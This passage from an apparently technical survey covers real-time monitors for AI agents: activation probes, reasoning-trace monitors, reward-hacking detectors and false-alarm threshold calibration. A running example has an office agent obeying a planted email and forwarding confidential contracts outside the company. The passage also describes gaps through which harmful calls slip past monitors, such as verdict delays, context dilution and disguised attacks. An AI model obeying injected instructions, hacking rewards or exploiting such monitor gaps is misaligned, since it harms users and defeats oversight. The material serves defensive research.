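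For further tests, Kramár and colleagues selected the design with ten-token windows. It computes an attention-weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest, so distant harmless text can't dilute an attack and an isolated token has less influence. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better, but raised the training cost 22-fold because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. The best probe from an automated search through about 2,500 designs also used a form of maximum and performed about as well as the selected one.

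The selected probe still had a higher weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.64% against 2.04%. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. When Flash handled the roughly 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the error fell below that of either monitor alone, although the uncertainty ranges are wide. The probe was much weaker on attacks that another model had disguised as stories, missing 42% of them while Flash missed 21%.

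These tests covered only incoming prompts, but the same dilution occurs when an agent has opened hundreds of files and its probe combines scores over the entire context. Restarting the calculation at the beginning of each reasoning trace would avoid most of this dilution, but would lose evidence that builds up across several steps.

### Alarms set off by single words

A probe with good average accuracy can still react to particular words. McKenzie and colleagues found that their attention probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its classification when they removed the word "emergency". For the office agent, words such as "confidential" or "forward", which are common in harmless emails, could have the same effect.

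He and colleagues think the problem comes partly from the rule for combining scores. They started with a sliding-window probe from earlier work at Anthropic. At each token, it averages the scores of the last 16 tokens to get a window score z̄ₜ. During training, windows with higher scores count for more, so the probe can reduce its loss by finding one word that reveals the answer. They changed the training score to the average of the eight highest windows and added a penalty for uneven window scores, but only on harmless examples. Applying the penalty to harmful examples as well reduced performance, perhaps because real evidence can appear in several separate places.

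| Training method, on Llama-3.1-8B | Biological tests: log-space AUROC | Chemical tests: log-space AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original sliding window | 65.35% | 78.93% |
| Eight highest windows | 78.83% | 80.96% |
| Eight highest windows and penalty | 82.15% | 81.68% |

Most of the improvement on the biological tests came from using eight windows. On the chemical tests, the whole gain was about as large as the variation between repeated training runs. He and colleagues also report a 35.55% gain in recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, but it is unclear whether this gain is relative or in percentage points.

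The gain is better established than its cause. He and colleagues argue that it comes from now requiring several windows to support a harmful verdict. But the windows overlap, so one token with a very high score raises 16 consecutive windows and can fill all eight places by itself. Some of the gain may come from spreading each training update over more of the text.

To test directly for keyword effects, He and colleagues wrote 448 harmless prompts that mention dangerous organisms or toxins in contexts such as crossword clues and typo corrections. Every probe did worse on these than on the main tests, as did a fine-tuned language model. The new training method beat the original sliding window by only 1.5 points of AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen, and it still produced false alarms on questions about a game in which the player spreads a disease. Segment-level training therefore reduces false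 alarms triggered by keywords, but an operator's test set should still include plenty of harmless text containing those words.

Smoothing also delays the alarm. When the probe is running, He and colleagues pass the 16-token average through an exponential moving average with α = 0.1. If the underlying score jumped from 0 to 1 and stayed there, the smoothed score would take 16 tokens to pass 0.5 and 31 to pass 0.9. At 50 tokens a second, that is about a third to two-thirds of a second. This delay is small in a 40-second trace but takes up a large part of a 60-token tool call.

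### From finished text to prefixes

Training data usually has one label per finished text, but a live probe has to score every prefix. A probe that performs well on whole traces can therefore fail early in a run.

A probe trained on whole traces may do worse on partial ones because it may have learned to detect closing sentences that state the plan, which don't exist yet at, say, token 400. Short prefixes also give noisier averages. If token scores were independent, the standard deviation of a mean over 20 tokens would be ten times that of a mean over 2,000. Real token scores are correlated, so the ratio will differ, but chance variation in the first few tokens may still push the average past a threshold set on whole traces.

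Copying the run's label onto every token also mislabels the early tokens. Token 5 of a harmful run counts as harmful even though the agent is still sorting suppliers. The probe can fit these labels only by using differences that exist from the start, such as the planted email, so it ends up detecting what the agent was exposed to rather than misbehaviour.

Training on random prefixes brings the training task closer to live use. The training program cuts each run at a random point, combines the scores up to that point, and compares the result with the run's outcome. It picks new cut points on each pass through the data. With cross-entropy loss and enough data, the best output for a given prefix is the share of runs with such a prefix that end in the harmful call. The probe should therefore give moderate scores while the outcome is open and higher ones as the agent commits to the call.

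The original sliding-window method in the experiments by He and colleagues is a partial version of this. It applies the exchange's label at every position but weights each position's loss in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), so early low-scoring windows in a harmful exchange hardly count. This handles the mismatch without anyone marking where the harm begins. But the published scores are for completed exchanges and don't measure how early the probe fires.

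The alternative is to label a fixed window before the onset as positive. If the onset is at token 2,040 and the window is 200 tokens, tokens 1,840 to 2,039 of the office run would be positive and earlier ones negative. This suits failures with a visible start. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), for example, trains probes to warn of loops in a model's output.

A window that is too short or too long mislabels tokens. If the office agent adopted the plan at token 1,400, the 200-token window would label the next 440 tokens negative and train the probe to give low scores while the agent was already planning to forward the folder. Extending the window back to token 500 would label some tokens positive from before the agent had mentioned the request. A reasonable compromise is to leave the uncertain tokens out of training and take the negatives from harmless runs at the same stage.

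### Frozen probes, adapted probes and their cost

A frozen probe reads activations from the unmodified model. An adapted probe also changes some of the model's weights, usually through a small set of added parameters called an adapter, so that the activations separate harmful from harmless runs more clearly. Because those changes would also alter what the agent writes, the original model has to generate each token, and the adapted copy has to process it in a second forward pass.

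McKenzie and colleagues estimated how many arithmetic operations different monitors need per token. The table's figures for adapted copies come from applying the same estimates to a second pass through Llama-3.3-70B.

| Monitor | Operations per token |
| --- | --- |
| Frozen probe, mean | 8,192 |
| Frozen attention probe | 16,384 |
| Llama-3.1-8B reading the text | 16 billion |
| Adapted copy of Llama-3.3-70B, stopping at layer 31 | About 54 billion |
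| Adapted copy of Llama-3.3-70B, all layers | 140 billion |

A full second pass roughly doubles the model's computation. The figures are estimates based on the models' dimensions. Those for frozen probes assume that the activations are already available, but moving activations off the accelerator takes some time, and operators who use a model through another company's interface may not have access to them. For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model classifier.

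The extra computation doesn't guarantee a better monitor. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, neither frozen nor adapted probes warned before most loops on Mistral. He et al. compared their 262,000-parameter probe with a language model fine-tuned as a classifier through an adapter of about 90 million parameters. On Llama, the two were almost equal on biological requests, with log-space AUROCs of 82.15% for the probe and 82.40% for the classifier. The probe was ten points better on chemical requests, and the classifier was 7.5 points better on general high-stakes conversations. It makes sense to start with a frozen probe and add a second pass only if it gives earlier or more reliable alarms on the operator's own runs.

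### A full pipeline for reward hacking

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) presents a complete pipeline that scores every token for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its work is scored instead of doing the task properly. For example, a model might fill an answer with keywords because the scoring rule counts them.

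The researchers trained six adapters for each of three small models, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. They trained a control adapter on ordinary instructions and a hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit scoring rules. The other four adapters used mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking data. The researchers trained the monitor on activations from only the control and hack adapters, so the mixtures tested whether it could handle models it had not seen.

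The monitor reads the last four layers. For each one, Wilhelm and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild every activation from a few active features out of a large set, here 8,000. They standardised the feature values, compressed them with principal component analysis (which keeps the directions in which the data vary most), and fitted a logistic classifier. For token t and layer ℓ, with activation h, the score is

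pₜ,ℓ = σ(wℓ · PCAℓ(Stdℓ(SAEℓ(hₜ,ℓ))) + bℓ).

The system averages these probabilities over all the tokens in the reasoning trace, then over the four layers, and flags the run if the result is at least 0.5. When the model answers without a trace, the system averages over the answer's tokens instead. By the same kind of estimate as above, the autoencoders add about 260 million operations per token on Llama, or 1.6% of the model's own computation. This is little computation compared with running a second model, but about 16,000 times as much as the attention probe uses on Llama-3.3-70B. Wilhelm and colleagues did not compare the pipeline with a plain logistic classifier on the same activations, so it is unclear what the extra steps contribute.

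The average score generally rose with the share of reward-hacking data. As a check on the monitor against behaviour, GPT-4o judged the answers that the models gave without a reasoning trace. The monitor's F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 for the mixed adapters and from 0.78 to 0.96 for the hack adapters. These figures are hard to interpret without the share of answers that GPT-4o judged to be hacks. If the share were 80%, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89.

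The timing of high scores differed sharply between models. Wilhelm and colleagues had the models write reasoning traces of about 64 to 512 tokens and averaged the scores in blocks of 64. The score was high early and then declined on Llama, but rose towards the end on Qwen. On Falcon, it rose late in the adapters trained on data with 5% or 10% reward hacking and was more even in the others. An operator could not assume from the Llama result that the same probe design would give early warning on Qwen.

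The training labels limit what these curves can show. Every token from the hack adapter counts as a hack, even in honest answers, and every token from the control adapter counts as harmless. The classifier can therefore succeed by recognising which adapter is running. The two adapters were trained on different datasets, so their outputs may differ in style as well as honesty. A high score at the start of a Llama trace could mean that the model is already preparing to exploit the scoring rule, or only that the hack adapter has changed the activations in some other way. The comparison with GPT-4o shows some connection to behaviour, but it covers whole answers and doesn't test timing within a trace.

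The system also makes only one decision per generation, after averaging scores over the complete trace, and nobody marked where the hacking began. The study therefore doesn't measure when an alarm would first sound or how much lead time it would give. To work as an early monitor, the system would have to apply a threshold to a running score. A running mean would work poorly for Qwen, because the low early scores would hold it down as the signal rose.

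Better labels could come from the mixed adapters. If the 50% adapter sometimes hacks and sometimes answers the same prompt honestly, both kinds of run share the same weights and prompt. A classifier trained to tell these runs apart could not succeed by recognising the adapter, so an early rise in its score would be much stronger evidence of a coming hack.

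## Building a monitor that reads an unfinished reasoning trace

A trace monitor needs only the text the agent is writing, so an operator can use one without access to the model's activations. But each reading takes far more compute than a probe's score, so the operator has to choose when the monitor reads. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by its view (the text it receives), its cadence (the points at which it reads) and its scoring function. A live monitor also needs a rule for unclear cases and a way to stop the agent.

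### Where to cut the trace

A monitor that reads the trace after every token would need 2,000 calls for the office agent's trace, most of them on half-finished sentences. "I should forward the" could continue with "folder as requested" or with "email to the security team".

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead waits for the end of each sentence before judging the text. It looks for harmful content in a model's reasoning and answers, such as instructions for crimes, not for harmful agent actions. Across five test sets, it flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences and 7.41% of safe responses at some point. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which judges every token, averages about 70% and 9% on the same sets. Judging by sentence may not explain the whole gap, because SentGuard's training data came from the same collection as one of the five test sets.

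*Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that most researchers who split reasoning traces cut them at every blank line, and it adds the condition that the text before the blank line must end a sentence. It advises against asking a language model to make the cuts, because they change from one attempt to the next and the model may alter the wording of the trace. Blank lines are easy to detect, but some models rarely write them, so a safer rule is to cut at a blank line or after 200 tokens, whichever comes first.

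For long tasks, a monitor can read the trace once per agent step, meaning one action and its result. This would be too late for the office agent, which does all its reasoning and makes the harmful call in a single step, so the folder would be gone before the monitor read anything.

### How much earlier text to resend

A monitor often can't judge a paragraph without the text before it. "That seems routine, so I'll include it" is alarming only if earlier text shows that "it" means sending the contracts to an outside address. The simplest solution is to resend the whole prefix at every reading. For a 2,000-token trace read every 200 tokens, this means reading 200 + 400 + … + 2,000 = 11,000 tokens. In general, a trace of L tokens read every k tokens requires reading L²/(2k) + L/2 tokens, so a 20,000-token trace read at the same interval requires about a million, almost a hundred times as many.

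The monitor also needs its instructions, the user's request and probably the emails. If these take up 1,500 tokens, ten readings add another 15,000.

Caching removes most of this repetition. Because later text doesn't change a token's activations, a server can store its results for earlier text and process only what is new, as long as the earlier text stays exactly the same. The prompt should therefore start with the instructions and emails, continue with the growing trace, and end with a short question. The monitor then processes the instructions, emails and trace once, and only the question ten times.

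Without caching, even a small monitor can use more computation than the agent it monitors. At two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a classifier with 4 billion parameters that rereads the whole prefix after every 25-token sentence would use about 650 trillion operations on the office trace. An agent with 70 billion parameters would use 280 trillion to write that trace. With caching, the classifier would need about 16 trillion, or 6% of the agent's computation.

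The operator could instead send only the last 400 tokens, but a reading at token 1,400 would miss the passage at token 900 where the agent says who wants the folder. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a more selective method for checking the logic of a trace. A language model breaks each paragraph into single statements and checks each one against the question and a ledger of earlier statements that passed. For the office agent, the ledger might record that the user asked only for a summary. But if the model leaves out a detail when it extracts the statements, later readings cannot recover it.

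Longer context can also make a monitor worse. Pramod and colleagues cite a finding by Arike and colleagues (2026) that monitors often do better when they see less. Arike and colleagues propose a method in which one model call quotes relevant passages and a second scores only the quotations, which doubles the number of calls. Pramod and colleagues also cite a study by Hills and colleagues (2026), in which an agent spread a hidden task across several code changes. Showing monitors more history did not help, and only a monitor that kept track of suspicious evidence as it built up caught the agent. An operator should therefore test whether a monitor does as well with a short record of the evidence as with the full prefix before deciding to resend everything.

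### How late the verdict arrives

If the agent generates 50 tokens a second and the monitor takes three seconds to return a verdict, the verdict arrives 150 tokens late. The monitor also won't see a sentence that begins just after one reading until the next. The table gives the longest total delay, in tokens, for the 2,000-token trace, with a three-second verdict and with a small classifier assumed to answer in 0.05 seconds.

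| Monitor reads after | Readings | Tokens read without caching | Delay, 3-second verdict | Delay, 0.05-second verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every token | 2,000 | 2,001,000 | 150 | 3 |
| Every 25-token sentence | 80 | 81,000 | 175 | 28 |
| Every 200 tokens | 10 | 11,000 | 350 | 203 |
| The whole trace | 1 | 2,000 | 2,150 | 2,003 |

With the slow monitor, reading after every sentence instead of every 200 tokens halves the longest delay but takes eight times as many readings. The agent finishes a sentence every half second, so six readings would have to run at once. With the fast classifier, almost all of the delay comes from waiting for the next reading to start, so reading after every sentence is much more worthwhile.

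Suppose that at token 1,410 the office agent decides to forward the folder. A monitor that reads the trace every 200 tokens reaches the decision at token 1,600 and returns its verdict at token 1,750, five seconds before the agent starts writing the call. If the agent decides at token 1,850 instead, it finishes the call at token 2,060 and the harness runs it 1.8 seconds before the verdict arrives.

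Caching shortens the time a monitor spends reading, but not the time it spends writing. At 50 tokens a second, a 100-token explanation takes two seconds to write. The monitor can give a one-word verdict first and explain it afterwards, but it then has to decide without writing out its reasoning.

### What to ask

The operator should ask the monitor about the same event they labelled. It is better to ask whether the agent has decided to do something the user didn't authorise, and to have the monitor quote the sentence that shows this decision, than to ask whether the trace mentions a suspicious request. The second question would set off an alarm at token 900 even in runs where the agent goes on to reject the request.

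Pramod and colleagues tested a similar distinction on about 6,200 agent transcripts. In their prompt-injection cases, the harmful and harmless transcripts contain the same kind of planted instruction and differ in whether the agent obeys it. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation reached 0.52, close to chance. Some of the content monitors received only what the user and tools had sent, so they had little basis for telling the two groups apart. The 0.99 may be too high, because the researchers had a model write the endings and told it whether to obey or refuse, and real agents may be less clear-cut.

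The operator must also choose whether to ask the monitor about only the newest paragraph or the whole prefix. Judging each new paragraph helps to locate where the failure begins, but gives the monitor only one chance to catch it. If the monitor misses the decision at token 1,400, the next paragraphs may contain only routine details about attaching a folder. Asking about the whole prefix gives the monitor another chance to catch the failure at every reading, but also another chance to raise a false alarm.

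### Allowing the answer "not yet clear"

At token 1,000, the office agent has mentioned the planted request but not decided what to do, so neither "safe" nor "unsafe" is a good answer. SentGuard has a third label, "uncertain", which the operator can treat as a reason to keep watching or to intervene early. Yu and colleagues first trained SentGuard on finished conversations and then added prefixes, taking more of them from around the first unsafe sentence.

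Tests of other monitors show why training on prefixes matters. On the test set that includes reasoning traces, Qwen3Guard-Gen, a classifier for finished responses, had an F1 of 95.3% on complete text, but it flagged 45% of the safe responses at some point when it was run after every sentence. LlamaGuard 3 had an F1 of 91.8% on complete text and flagged 59% of safe responses during streaming. GPT-5.5, a general model without special training for the task, flagged only 7% of safe responses but was slow to detect unsafe ones, catching 31% within two sentences and 89% within six.

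The operator has to specify what happens after an unclear verdict. The monitor could read again after the next sentence instead of waiting 200 tokens, or a stronger model could take over. Once the agent has finished writing the call, the monitor must either allow or block it. If every verdict before then was "not yet clear", the monitor has given no early warning.

### Stopping the generator

The simplest arrangement is to pause the agent during each reading. Ten three-second pauses would add 30 seconds to the office agent's 40-second trace, while ten 0.05-second pauses would add half a second. The delay also depends on how the software restarts generation. *TRACES* (2026), which classifies reasoning steps to stop models from reasoning too long, reports that checking after each step lowered generation speed by around 10% to 30% on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Its measurements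 for the 8-billion model vary more widely than that, with speed falling from 43.0 tokens a second to about 42 in two settings and to 28.2 in another.

Alternatively, the monitor can run in parallel and send a stop signal if it detects a problem. SentGuard checks one sentence while the model writes the next, and a buffer hides each sentence from the user until the check finishes. For an agent, the harness can hold the finished tool call until the last verdict arrives. In the example where the agent decides at token 1,850, this would delay the call by 1.8 seconds and keep the folder inside the company. The early monitor would then also act as an action gate.

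### A real-time monitor for reasoning errors

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built a complete system of this kind. It looks for nine types of reasoning error, including misreading the question, miscalculating, looping and drifting away from the task. Some errors arise naturally and others result from attacks. The system doesn't look for harmful actions, but an operator could adapt its design to do so.

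The monitor treats each passage between blank lines as a step. After every step, it sends the original problem and all the steps so far to an ordinary language model, with a description of the nine errors. The model is prompted to judge only the newest step and to ignore guesses and self-questioning. It returns a verdict, an error type, a confidence between 0 and 1, a quotation and an explanation, in a machine-readable format. The reasoning model keeps writing during this check, and an interrupt signal halts it if the monitor finds an error.

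The main test measured how often the monitor picked out exactly the first faulty step in 450 faulty traces. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of the prompt without the list of errors.

| Model used as monitor | With the list of errors | Without the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 87.11% | 63.11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 83.56% | 78.67% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.56% | 66.89% |
| GPT-4o | 68.67% | 66.00% |

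For comparison, a model trained to score steps in mathematical solutions reached 68.00%. Describing the errors helped Gemini most with failures that affect the whole course of the reasoning. It located 2% of loops without the list of error descriptions and 94% with it. This is good evidence for describing the particular failure in the prompt instead of asking whether anything is wrong.

With Gemini-3-Flash, the monitor flagged two of 193 correct traces (1.04%), so few that the true rate could easily be 3%. The traces were solutions to mathematical problems, which the monitor is probably less likely to flag by mistake than a trace in which an agent discusses a planted request and then rejects it.

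Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the monitor in the live tests. One attack, BadChain, puts faulty worked examples in the prompt to make the model reach a wrong answer. It succeeded on 78% of questions against DeepSeek-V3.2 without the monitor and on none with it. But a halted run produces no wrong answer, so a monitor that halted every run would also reduce the attack's success rate to zero. The 1.04% false-alarm rate is for Gemini, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o halts harmless runs.

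The latency results are also hard to apply to ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues took measurements only under attack and their figures include the time saved by halting runs early. Under BadChain, monitored runs took 4% longer than normal ones. Under an attack that traps the model in a loop, the monitor cut the running time from over 428 seconds to less than four.

In one case, a model got stuck in a loop without writing any blank lines, so the monitor received the entire loop as a single step. The monitor tried to quote it and reached its own output limit. Total time rose from 41.92 to 50.06 seconds. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a maximum step length, which would have prevented this.

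### The cost of judging without the conclusion

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) compares judging an unfinished trace with judging a complete one. Three frontier models wrote 237 solutions, in numbered steps, to 79 difficult physics questions. Physicists and language models labelled the first false step, and the lead author resolved disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 107 contained an error.

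Eight language models then acted as monitors. In one condition, a monitor read the whole solution and made one decision. In the stepwise condition, it saw the problem and the solution up to the current step, and decided whether that step contained the first error. A solution counted as flagged if the monitor answered yes at any step. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of clean solutions passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

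| Mean over eight monitors | Step by step | Whole solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.614 | 0.637 |
| Faulty solutions with the first error located exactly | 0.196 | 0.261 |
| Faulty solutions missed | 0.422 | 0.383 |

The difference in balanced accuracy is small, and the stepwise score falls within the whole-solution score's 95% interval of 0.605 to 0.666. The loss in locating errors is clearer, because the stepwise score of 0.196 falls below the whole-solution interval of 0.212 to 0.312.

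Each time a monitor judges a trace, it has another chance to raise a false alarm. If each reading had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, ten readings would flag 18% of clean traces and 80 readings would flag 80%. Yeadon and colleagues raise this concern. One of their monitors, DeepSeek V4 Flash, flagged about 82% of clean solutions when judging step by step, but it flagged 92% when reading whole solutions, so stepwise reading didn't cause its high false-alarm rate. The averages imply that the eight monitors passed about 65% of clean solutions with either method. Their lower accuracy when judging step by step therefore seems to come mainly from missed errors.

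Some of these misses may occur because the monitor hasn't seen the conclusion. A monitor that sees the final answer can check whether it is plausible, or solve the problem independently and compare results, then search backwards for the mistake. At token 1,400 of the office trace, the monitor similarly has no finished call showing the outside address, and an ambiguous phrase such as "complete the verification" may not seem dangerous yet.

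Another experiment by Yeadon and colleagues shows how much monitors depend on the conclusion. When monitors were given the correct answer, their balanced accuracy rose to 0.796. When they were told that a solution's wrong answer was correct, they flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when given the true answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact error without a reference answer, but in 98 of those cases it passed the same solution after being given the false answer.

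The missing conclusion may not have caused the lower stepwise scores. Yeadon and colleagues point out that their stepwise condition also divides the solution into pieces and asks for many decisions instead of one. A cleaner test would ask for one decision on each solution, with and without its final step. The errors were also ordinary physics mistakes, and a harmful plan may be easier or harder to recognise. If the agent conceals its purpose when reasoning, a trace monitor has even less evidence to use.

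### A trained monitor that reads agent steps

A trace monitor doesn't have to be a large language model. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read an agent's run one step at a time and warn that the task will fail. Because it predicts task failure rather than misbehaviour, a run could count as a success even if the office agent forwarded the contracts, as long as it also wrote a good summary.

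PrefixGuard first converts each step into a record of the action, tool, arguments, result and status. It represents the record by 4,096 weighted counts of words and word pairs, then estimates the probability that it belongs to each of 16 or 32 learned categories. A recurrent network updates the estimated risk of failure, carrying a small summary from step to step so that the monitor doesn't need to reread the run. The monitor makes no language-model calls while scoring, and it learns only from whether each finished run succeeded.

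The operator chooses a warning horizon, which is how far ahead the monitor looks for failure, such as within the next three steps or at any later time. Huang and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each horizon and set each threshold on held-out successful runs, so that nominally 10% of successful runs would raise an alarm. They tested the monitors on four benchmarks: WebArena (web browsing), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (varied tasks that draw on written skills) and TerminalBench (command-line work).

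Recall, averaged over horizons, ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. The average lead ranged from 15% to 39% of the run's length, counting missed failures as zero. The table shows the shortest and longest horizons.

| Benchmark and horizon | Actual false-alarm rate | Recall | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena, 3 steps | 7.4% | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| WebArena, any time | 9.1% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
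| τ²-Bench, 3 steps | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| τ²-Bench, any time | 10.8% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench, 3 steps | 9.0% | 74.1% | 5.9% |
| SkillsBench, any time | 10.1% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench, 3 steps | 9.5% | 96.4% | 22.4% |
| TerminalBench, any time | 10.9% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

The actual false-alarm rate exceeded 10% on τ²-Bench in every training run and at every horizon, with averages between 10.8% and 13.1%. The method limits the rate only on average over possible calibration and test data, so an individual deployment can exceed the limit.

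A monitor with high recall can also give too little warning. A simple anomaly detector caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but its average lead was only 4% to 8% of the run, which is less than one step on a ten-step task.

PrefixGuard probably scores higher than it would on unfamiliar tasks, because runs of the same tasks appear in both its training and test data. Huang and colleagues did not test it on unseen tasks or agents. A simpler network that averaged the word counts of the whole prefix did at least as well in 15 of the 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon, so it is a sensible first model to try.

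For comparison, Huang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model not trained for the task, to estimate the chance of failure within three steps. They scored its estimates by the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score roughly the proportion of cases that are positive.

| Benchmark | Random score | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | PrefixGuard |
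| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena | 0.298 | 0.450 | 0.836 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.087 | 0.396 | 0.699 |
| SkillsBench | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| TerminalBench | 0.070 | 0.107 | 0.556 |

The language model did no better than chance on SkillsBench and little better than chance on TerminalBench. But its task was unusually hard without training data, because a run that would fail ten steps later counted as negative. The model therefore had to predict when a run would end as well as whether it would fail. It was also scored on only 200 prefixes per benchmark, and on three of the four benchmarks fewer than 20 of those would typically be positive. The comparison supports training a monitor on the operator's own runs, but it is weak evidence about whether a language model can recognise a harmful plan in a reasoning trace.

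To use PrefixGuard against misbehaviour, an operator would need to replace its success labels with labels for unauthorised actions. Huang and colleagues checked customer-service runs against five explicit rules for tool use, such as cancelling only orders that are still pending, and found violations in 21 of 265 successful runs. Because these runs were labelled as successes, the failure monitor would have learned to treat runs like them as harmless.

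## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

A monitor that ranks runs well may still have no useful threshold. Suppose monitors A and B score the same 100 harmless office runs along with some harmful ones, and both have an AUROC of 0.92. Monitor A gives its eight highest scores to harmless runs and puts every harmful run just below them. Its AUROC is 0.92 because each harmful run outranks 92 of the 100 harmless ones. But any threshold low enough to catch a harmful run raises at least eight false alarms. Monitor B puts 84% of the harmful runs above every harmless run and scores the rest no better than chance, which also gives 0.92 (0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5). If the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of harmless runs, monitor A catches no harmful runs and monitor B catches about 85% of them.

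### How repeated checks multiply false alarms

Suppose an early monitor checks a harmless run n times, and each check independently has probability p of raising a false alarm. The probability of no false alarms is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Checks per run | Runs with a false alarm, at 5% per check | Runs with a false alarm, at 1% per check | Rate per check that keeps runs at 5% |
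| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 4.9% | 1.02% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% | 0.51% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 18.2% | 0.26% |
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 0.0026% |

A trace monitor that reads the office agent's reasoning every 200 tokens makes ten checks. A probe that scores all 2,000 tokens could wrongly fire on only about one token in 39,000 if it is to raise false alarms on no more than 5% of healthy responses. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* includes a similar calculation for real responses, which were mostly shorter. At the same 5% limit, a reference monitor that flagged tokens at random could flag only about one in 10,000.

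Real scores are correlated from one check to the next. A running average barely changes between token 1,000 and token 1,001, and a trace monitor that misclassifies a supplier's request as an attack at one reading will probably do so again at the next. The false-alarm rate for the whole run is p if all n checks always give the same result, and np, capped at 100%, if no two checks ever fire on the same run. Ten checks at 5% each could therefore produce false alarms on anywhere from 5% to 50% of runs, compared with 40.1% if the checks were independent.

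The false-alarm rate per check doesn't show where in this range a monitor falls, so the operator has to measure the rate on whole runs. If 14.3% of runs raised a false alarm, the ten checks would be behaving like three independent ones. When checks are correlated, fewer runs raise false alarms, but the same kinds of run may raise one every time, such as any task involving a supplier who ends each email with "please forward".

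### Calibrating on whole tasks

The operator can deal with both problems by counting false alarms per unit of work that an alarm affects. If an alarm interrupts the user, the unit is the user's task, however many tokens, readings or attempts it contains. If an alarm only sends one tool call to a second model for checking, the unit could be the call.

The operator runs the finished monitor on harmless tasks and records the highest score in each. These tasks must be separate from the training data, because a monitor tends to give misleadingly low scores to harmless examples it was trained on. A task raises a false alarm exactly when its highest score crosses the threshold, so these maxima already account for repeated checks and the correlation between them. The operator sorts the maxima, decides how many may lie above the threshold, and sets it accordingly. The threshold then stays fixed while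 the operator measures recall and false alarms on a third set of tasks.

The simplest rule lets the budgeted share of calibration tasks cross the threshold, so a 5% budget allows five out of 100. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* uses this rule. The resulting threshold can be slightly too low because the operator has fitted it to those particular tasks.

Huang and colleagues set PrefixGuard's threshold with a conformal rule that accounts for one future task. If the new task comes from the same source as the m calibration tasks, its maximum score is equally likely to fall in any of the m + 1 places when all the maximums are ranked together. For a false-alarm budget α, the rule ranks the calibration maximums from lowest to highest and puts the threshold just above the one in place ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉. With 100 calibration tasks and a 5% budget, this is place 96, so four calibration tasks lie above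 the threshold. The rule keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget only on average.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies a stricter rule, which allows at most 5% of possible calibration sets to give a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the budget. The table shows how many calibration tasks may score above the threshold under each rule when the budget is 5%.

| Harmless calibration tasks | Simple share | Within budget on average | Within budget with 95% confidence |
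| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 | 1 | 0 | No valid threshold |
| 59 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 372 | 18 | 17 | 11 |

### Why a 5% budget needs at least 59 harmless tasks

The highest threshold the calibration data can supply is the largest of the m maxima. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless tasks would exceed. This threshold is too low only if all m calibration tasks stay below t. Each does so with probability 0.95, so they all do with probability 0.95ᵐ. This is 5.1% for 58 tasks and 4.8% for 59, so 59 is the smallest number that gives 95% confidence.

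In general, the operator needs m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α) tasks, where α is the budget and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With δ at 5%, the operator needs 29 tasks for a 10% budget, 299 for a 1% budget and 2,995 for a 0.1% budget.

These tasks must be independent. Ten attempts at one task, or the 2,000 tokens of one trace, count as a single task. Fifty-nine tasks are only enough for a threshold above every calibration task's score, which may be so high that the monitor misses most harmful runs. More calibration tasks let the operator lower the threshold safely, but they don't help if harmful and harmless runs get similar scores.

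### Which harmless tasks to include

A false-alarm rate applies only to the kind of harmless case the operator collected. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained probes on six open models to detect whether an agent had just read a planted instruction. In the usual training data, the harmless examples are other moments from attacked runs. Probes trained on this data had near-perfect AUROCs on the usual test, but a classifier that used only seven numbers, describing position in the conversation and text lengths, also scored 0.91 to 0.98.

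Kale and Vishwanath then tested the probes on harmless cases that closely resembled the attacks. The table gives the median share of these cases that the probes flagged at the default threshold of 0.5.

| Harmless case | Usual training data | With matched harmless examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
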